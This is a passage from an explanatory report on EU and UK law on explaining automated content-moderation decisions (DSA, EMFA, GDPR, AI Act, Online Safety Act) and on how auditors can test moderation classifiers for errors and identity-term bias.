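Online platforms other than small ones must also send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Each entry records the restriction, the ground for it and the type of content. It also has space for a written explanation. Separate fields record whether automation detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. TikTok's harassment entry from May 2026, for example, records automation in both the detection and the decision.

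The database has no field for a classifier's score or an attribution. It also doesn't distinguish a new decision by a classifier from a match with a post the platform had already removed. The biggest limitation for researchers is that the entries don't include the posts, so a researcher can see that a platform called a post hate speech but can't check whether it was.

Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) analysed a sample of 131 million statements from November 2023. They found some gains in transparency, but concluded that compliance remained problematic because the database's structure left platforms a lot of discretion. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) examined 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and found that they made the vast majority of the decisions automatically and applied them uniformly across the EU. It also criticised the lack of data on language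 and differences in how platforms filled in the entries.

Both studies tell us more about how platforms report their decisions than about whether the decisions were right. The label "partly automated" may mean that a moderator examined the post carefully, or that someone approved a long list of flags. The newer reporting rules haven't settled these problems. At its workshop with the largest platforms, the Commission discussed the use of category labels, data quality, and inconsistencies between the database and the platforms' own reports.

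The database can still help identify differences worth investigating, such as when one platform automates nearly all its hate speech removals and a similar one automates few. Explaining such a difference requires access to posts and systems, which the DSA gives auditors and regulators separate powers to obtain.

### Advance notice for media organisations

An ordinary user can receive the statement of reasons when the restriction starts, but Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act gives recognised media organisations an earlier warning. A very large platform that plans to remove their content under its own rules must first explain why and give them 24 hours to reply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026). The time to reply can be shorter in a crisis.

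ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, says the safeguards have been available since August 2025 and also cover demotion. Platforms must prioritise these organisations' appeals. But they can still remove the content after considering the reply, and they don't have to give advance notice for illegal content or for certain measures the DSA requires, such as those protecting minors.

To qualify, a media organisation must declare, among other things, that it is editorially independent, that it is subject to recognised editorial standards or regulation, and that it doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) make clear that the protection then covers AI-generated content that has been through such a review.

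Suppose a newsroom publishes an article debunking the skunk meme and includes a copy of it. The platform's classifier flags the article, so the newsroom has a day to reply. It needs to know that the meme caused the flag and which rule the platform thinks the article breaks. An attribution could confirm that the score came mostly from the picture, but the newsroom would answer that it was reporting on the meme, not endorsing it.

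It is unclear how well this works in practice. Digital Watch's *EMFA guidance sets expectations for Big Tech media protections* reports that the European Broadcasting Union welcomed the Commission's guidance but warned that major platforms were still delaying compliance.

### When the GDPR treats moderation as an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some users a further right to an explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. The platform may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 15 of the GDPR, which is separate from Article 15 of the DSA, then lets the person request meaningful information about the logic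 involved.

A removal can still fall under Article 22 even if a person approves it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, says in its draft guidelines (2025) that a decision still counts as solely automated if human involvement isn't meaningful, or if the person "draws strongly" on the system's recommendation. The EDPB took that phrase from a 2023 court ruling on credit scores. Reviewers need the authority and competence to change the result. A platform whose moderators uphold 99.9 per cent of flags would struggle to show that their review is meaningful, unless it could also show that the flags were nearly always right.

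For Article 22 to apply, the effect on the user also has to be serious enough. The draft guidelines say only that some removals could significantly affect users. Losing an account that provides someone's income might qualify, but having one meme removed probably wouldn't. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that a European authority fined a company for deactivating accounts without human assessment when its system detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The investigation followed complaints from 171 people. The company can still appeal, and the case wasn't about speech, but it shows how an automated account restriction can fall under Article 22.

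Meta objected that the draft applied Article 22 to routine moderation, although the article covers only decisions with serious effects, and that it would require human review on an impossible scale. The first objection is reasonable for most decisions about single posts. The second is weaker because Article 22 allows fully automated decisions where a law authorises them and provides safeguards.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form on 17 September 2026, partly address these concerns. According to the EDPB's report on the consultation (2026), the final version recognises content moderation as a substantial public interest and treats the DSA as providing suitable safeguards for automated decisions. This matters because automated decisions generally can't use sensitive data, such as political opinions or ethnic origin, without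 either a substantial public interest or the person's explicit consent. But the change is in the section on reports of illegal content, so it is less certain how far it covers removals that a platform initiates under its own rules.

The GDPR could also leave some users with less explanation. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, considers a politician who asks a platform to remove a false post about her (*In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, 2026). The DSA's notice and appeal rules apply if she complains of defamation, but if she complains that the post misuses her personal data, she could argue that the platform shouldn't notify the author or allow an appeal. Keller thinks a December 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice makes national courts substantially more likely to accept such arguments, though they haven't yet settled the question.

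### What the Court of Justice required in C-203/22

In the leading case on explaining automated decisions, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary of its judgment, says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how.

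Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that a company could instead explain to what extent a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual edit, and is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a method from the technical literature. But the court offered it as one option and didn't require any particular method.

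The words "actually applied" also suggest that faithfulness matters more than plausibility. A fluent, sensible explanation wouldn't meet this standard if the system had made the decision on a different basis. A list of Shapley values could be faithful and still fail, because an ordinary user would learn very little from "image 2.0, text 2.5".

A company can't refuse an explanation simply by calling its system a trade secret. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the company must submit the information to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

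It isn't clear how the ruling would apply to a classifier's decision about a meme. A credit score uses facts about a person, such as income and debts, while a content classifier mainly uses the words and pixels the person posted. The ruling would be easier to apply if an account's earlier violations had contributed to a suspension, because those are plainly data about the user.

### The AI Act's high-risk list

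Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and use a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit, policing and border control. Annex III doesn't include classifiers that detect hate speech, graphic violence or misleading captions, so Article 86 doesn't give the skunk post's author a right to an explanation.

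The list could cover a system that infers people's emotions from their faces, or one that uses biometric data to sort people by ethnicity or another protected characteristic, even if a platform used it for moderation. It could also cover a system that evaluates gig workers and helps decide whether to close their accounts. The list also includes systems intended to influence how people vote. A classifier that flags false claims about polling dates doesn't have that purpose, although a politician whose posts it removed might dispute this.

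The duties for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027, as National Law Review notes. Article 86 applies only to systems classified as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before then. It doesn't specify attributions or any other technique.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has no equivalent of Article 17, so it gives users no general right to an individual statement of reasons. If a service uses proactive technology, including classifiers, to meet its main duties on illegal content, its terms must describe the kind of technology, when the service uses it and how it works. This description is general, so a service can write it once for all its users.

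Users can complain if a service removes their content because it considers the content illegal, or if they think proactive technology has restricted their content in a way the service's terms don't allow. A user who isn't given a specific reason may find it hard to make either complaint well.

News publishers get more protection. Services in the Act's top category must notify a recognised publisher before restricting its content, give reasons, and allow a reasonable time for a reply, with exceptions for content that could make the service legally liable. The EU's rule for media organisations is similar but sets a fixed 24-hour period.

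## What auditors can learn from attributions

A statement of reasons covers one post, but an auditor also needs to know how the classifier behaves across many posts, languages and groups of people. Suppose a classifier removes the comment "gay people should be locked up", and an attribution gives most of the score to "gay". A moderator would be right to uphold the removal. But if "gay" gets a similar attribution in "my gay brother got married on Saturday", the classifier has a fault that nobody could have established from the first comment.

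### From many attributions to a suspected shortcut

To look for such faults, an auditor can compute attributions for a few thousand posts and group the results. For text, the simplest summary is a table of words. It is more useful with separate averages for comments that people have judged harmful and harmless, as in this invented example in log-odds:

| Word | Comments containing it | Average attribution in harmful comments | Average attribution in harmless comments |
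|---|---|---|---|
| "stupid" | 400 | +1.9 | +0.6 |
| "gay" | 150 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| "Saturday" | 220 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The word "stupid" adds much less to the score in harmless comments than in harmful ones, so the classifier seems to take some context into account. "Gay" adds nearly the same amount in both, which suggests that the classifier uses the word as a shortcut. Averaging each word's contribution across all comments would have hidden this difference.

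Photos are harder to summarise because the important object can be anywhere in the frame. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar LRP maps into clusters. In one cluster of horse photos, the relevance fell on a source tag that appeared on about a fifth of all the horse photos. When the team pasted the tag onto a photo of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

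That edit is much stronger evidence than the cluster, and the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is one reason for an auditor to require the edit.

Attributions can also help an auditor choose posts to examine. Counterfactual Modality Attribution, for example, could pick out posts where the classifier relied unusually heavily on the photo. But an auditor can't estimate the whole service's error rate from posts chosen for their odd explanations.

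### Words for identity groups

Toxicity classifiers have often given high scores to harmless comments because they mention a group of people. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Lucas Dixon and colleagues traced this to the training data, which came from Wikipedia discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments, so a model could reduce its training error by treating the word as a sign of toxicity.

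To test for this, they put different identity terms into the same toxic and harmless sentences. If a classifier treats the terms alike, its error rates should be the same for all of them. Their measure for false flags adds up the differences:

Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the share of all harmless sentences that the classifier flags, and FPRₜ is the share among harmless sentences containing term *t*. Suppose the overall rate is 5 per cent, but it is 20 per cent for "gay", 12 per cent for "Muslim" and 4 per cent for "tall". The absolute differences from the overall rate sum to 15 + 7 + 1 = 23 percentage points. This sum grows as testers add terms, so two audits are comparable only if they use the same list. Testers can compute a similar sum for the toxic sentences that the classifier misses.

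Dixon and colleagues then added harmless text containing the affected terms to the training data. This reduced the differences without lowering overall quality, which supports their diagnosis.

Newer classifiers still have the problem. *Lost in Moderation* (David Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services frequently relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much counterspeech and too many reclaimed slurs, but they also missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. A platform that simply taught its classifier to ignore identity terms could therefore wrongly flag fewer posts but miss more implicit hate.

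An edited comment is a fair test only if the tester knows the right label after the edit. "I'm a gay man" and "I'm a tall man" are both harmless, so their scores should be similar. Replacing "gay" with "tall" in "that's so gay" removes the insult, so the score should fall. People should therefore label the edited comments as well as the originals.

Error rates on real posts can reveal biases that word replacements miss. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets labeled tweets by self-identified African Americans as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. A dialect involves spelling and grammar as well as vocabulary, so a table of single words might not show this bias. The datasets' human labels had a similar bias, so an auditor who reused them would count some wrong flags as correct.

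### How many posts to check

An auditor who draws ten removals at random and finds all ten justified has learned little about the error rate. If a share *p* of all removals is wrong, the chance of drawing *n* correct ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper limit on the error rate at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Removals checked, none wrong | Upper limit on the error rate |
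|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger samples, 3/n is a good approximation. A single wrong removal among 300 raises the limit from 1.0 to about 1.6 per cent.

A limit for the whole service doesn't apply to each language or group within it. To get a 1 per cent limit for each of the EU's 24 official languages, an auditor needs at least 7,200 removals. Doing the same for five identity groups in each language takes 36,000. Few auditors could read that many, so aggregated attributions are useful for deciding which groups to check first.

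Auditors also can't learn what the classifier missed by examining removed posts. If one in 1,000 of the posts left online is hateful, a random sample of 300 has a 74 per cent chance of containing none. The auditor can oversample posts that scored just below the threshold, but then has to weight the results to correct for this.

Suppose a platform leaves a million posts online, of which 10,000 scored close to the threshold. The auditor checks 500 of those and finds 50 hateful ones, then checks 500 of the other 990,000 and finds one. The estimated number of missed hateful posts is 1,000 + 1,980 = 2,980. Two-thirds of that estimate comes from a single post, so the auditor should check many more of the low-scoring posts.

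Appeals are no substitute for a random sample, because people choose which decisions to dispute. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes under the DSA, overturned about 75 per cent of the platform decisions it reviewed (News, *Social media platforms fail to remove reported scams, EU report finds*, 2026), but that doesn't mean that platforms get three in four of all their decisions wrong.

### What EU audits have to test

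Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU can come under the DSA's strictest rules. Article 37 then requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, as Google (2025) explains in its reply to its auditors. The audit covers the company's main DSA duties and any codes of conduct it has joined under the DSA.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. Auditors must always test the platform's internal controls, such as its quality checks on removals, and must analyse its compliance with each duty. But they have to test an algorithmic system itself only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider a test necessary.

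The regulation's introductory recitals go further and recommend testing algorithmic systems, for example by independently reproducing accuracy figures, running the systems in a simulated environment, or trying to defeat them with difficult inputs. But recitals help people interpret a law and don't create duties by themselves. An auditor with no doubts about a platform could therefore submit no posts to the classifier and just confirm that the platform's staff check a sample of removals every week.

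Auditors have to assess whether a platform's public reports, including the accuracy figures that the DSA requires, contain material errors or omissions. Suppose a platform reports that 5 per cent of its automated removals are wrong, but an auditor finds 30 wrong ones in a random sample of 300. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate is about 7 to 14 per cent, so the auditor has good reason to question the reported figure.

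The auditor must choose a representative sample without interference from the platform and justify its size. Where relevant, the auditor must also consider particular groups, such as minorities. The regulation doesn't set a minimum number of posts.

A weakness in these rules is that auditors base their criteria on benchmarks the platform supplies. A classifier could meet a benchmark of 95 per cent overall accuracy while wrongly flagging a fifth of harmless comments about gay people. The auditor can criticise the benchmark and still find the platform compliant, with a conclusion of "positive with comments".

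The regulation does not require attributions, but they would fit its definition of a test, which includes measurements and experiments on algorithmic systems. An auditor who used them would therefore have to attach the documentation and results to the audit report.

### What the audit reports show

The audits respond to a long-standing doubt about whether platforms' own figures are reliable and complete, as Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, an analysis of the audit reports of 19 very large platforms and search engines. Between the first and second years, auditors' positive opinions rose from 72 to 79 per cent and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Such comparisons can cover only published reports, so KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026) left out Temu and XNXX.com, which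 hadn't published one by December 2025.

Platforms may have improved, but they also choose and pay their auditors. FTI Consulting was more critical of X than other auditors were of their clients, and some of its unfavourable findings concerned duties the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO, as DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports. Such a change could produce better opinions without any improvement in the service. However, at least one client, Pornhub, kept FTI after a negative finding, and FTI rated it non-compliant on protecting minors two years running.

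Readers need the test descriptions to understand how an auditor reached an opinion. The report that X (2025) published for August 2024 to June 2025 lists the auditor's test procedures in an appendix, with their nature, timing and results.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) was published on 1 December, when some of the reports were not yet out. Child safety and generative AI were among the main themes in the platforms' risk assessments and audits. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70 per cent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether this was all the synthetic content on the platform. To judge TikTok's classifier, an auditor would need to know how many of those labels were wrong and how many synthetic videos had no label.

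It is unclear whether any auditor has used attributions on a moderation classifier. Tech Policy Press, which published the overview, has put the reports in a public library. The library's search matches exact words, so anyone looking for attributions should also try "SHAP", "saliency" and "feature importance".

### Access for regulators and researchers

The DSA gives regulators and researchers separate routes to information about the largest platforms.

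| Provision | Who gets access | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Article 37 and the audit regulation | The auditor | Necessary data, including personal data, plus IT systems, test environments and staff |
| Article 40, regulators | The Commission and the national regulator where the platform is established | Data for checking compliance, and explanations of how algorithmic systems work and how the platform tests them |
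| Article 40, researchers | Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | Data for studying systemic risks in the EU and measures against them |
| Article 69 | Commission inspectors | Premises, records and explanations of algorithms and data handling |
| Article 72 | The Commission, with outside experts if it appoints them | Databases and algorithms, with explanations |

Article 40 also entitles researchers who meet certain conditions to publicly accessible data, such as the comments and likes on a post. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the Commission has preliminarily found that the two companies failed to provide this access adequately. Public data wouldn't be enough to audit wrongful removals, because the removed posts are no longer public.

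### Queries or weights

An auditor who can only submit posts and read the labels can still measure error rates and test edited comments. If the service also returns scores, the auditor can use LIME, KernelSHAP and the four-score calculation for image and text. Hartmann and colleagues' results show that queries alone can reveal a classifier's reliance on identity terms.

An auditor who has the model's weights can also use Integrated Gradients, LRP and weight randomisation, and can keep a fixed copy while the platform updates its own. Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that inspecting a model's internals allows stronger tests than querying it. They also want auditors to see training data and documentation, which could show where a shortcut came from.

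An auditor looking for identity-term bias needs access to real posts and moderation records more than access to the model's weights. An auditor can't tell from the weights which posts the platform removed, which threshold it used or whether a moderator changed the result. With either kind of access, the auditor also needs to check that the system being tested is the one users face. They can do this by running a random selection of logged posts through the supplied model and comparing the scores with those in the log.

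### Records for repeating an explanation

A platform that gives an auditor a heatmap should also provide enough information to produce it again.

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Original photo and text, including any text the software extracted | A compressed photo or a corrected caption may get another score |
| Model version and, for a language model, the full prompt | An update can change the score and the attribution |
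| Original score and the threshold in force | The score confirms that the rerun matches, and the threshold shows why it led to a removal |
| Reference input | Replacing roses with a grey rectangle can remove an interaction |
| Method settings, such as the number of samples and the division into regions | LIME can rank words differently with other weights or too few samples |
| Random seed and software version | Two sampling runs can highlight different regions |

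With these records, an auditor can check that the platform really obtained the heatmap it supplied. The auditor should then vary the seed and the reference input, because a result that appears with only one choice of these is a poor basis for a finding.

Outside reviewers often lack even the original post. Google shared only two of more than 850 items that Appeals Centre Europe requested, according to the Turkish news report *ACE, ilk şikayette kaldırılmayan içeriklerin yüzde 74'ünü itirazla kaldırttı*. The audit regulation refers to a duty to keep documents supporting a platform's risk assessments for at least three years, but that duty doesn't extend to every removed post and its score.

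### Privacy and security objections

The audit regulation explicitly gives auditors access to personal data where the audit requires it. Platforms can object that removed posts contain private photos, health details or political opinions, and that keeping them for auditors puts users at risk. This is a good reason to limit how many posts they keep and for how long. The EDPB also considers that collecting less personal data may help reduce the risks a large platform creates. A platform can keep a random sample instead of everything, remove account names and let auditors work on its own secure systems. Tests with comments written by the auditor need no user data.

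The security objection is that people could use detailed explanations to evade or copy a classifier. Copying is a real risk, because Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that gradient explanations can quickly reveal the model behind them. A list of the words that raise a hate score would also help people evade the classifier by avoiding those words.

These arguments are stronger against publishing weights and detailed attributions than against showing them to an auditor who has a duty of confidentiality. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on site. The DSA also allows platforms to remove confidential or security-sensitive details from the public version of an audit report if regulators receive the full version. When vetted researchers request data, a platform can object that access would create significant security weaknesses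 or expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way of providing the data or other data that would serve the purpose.
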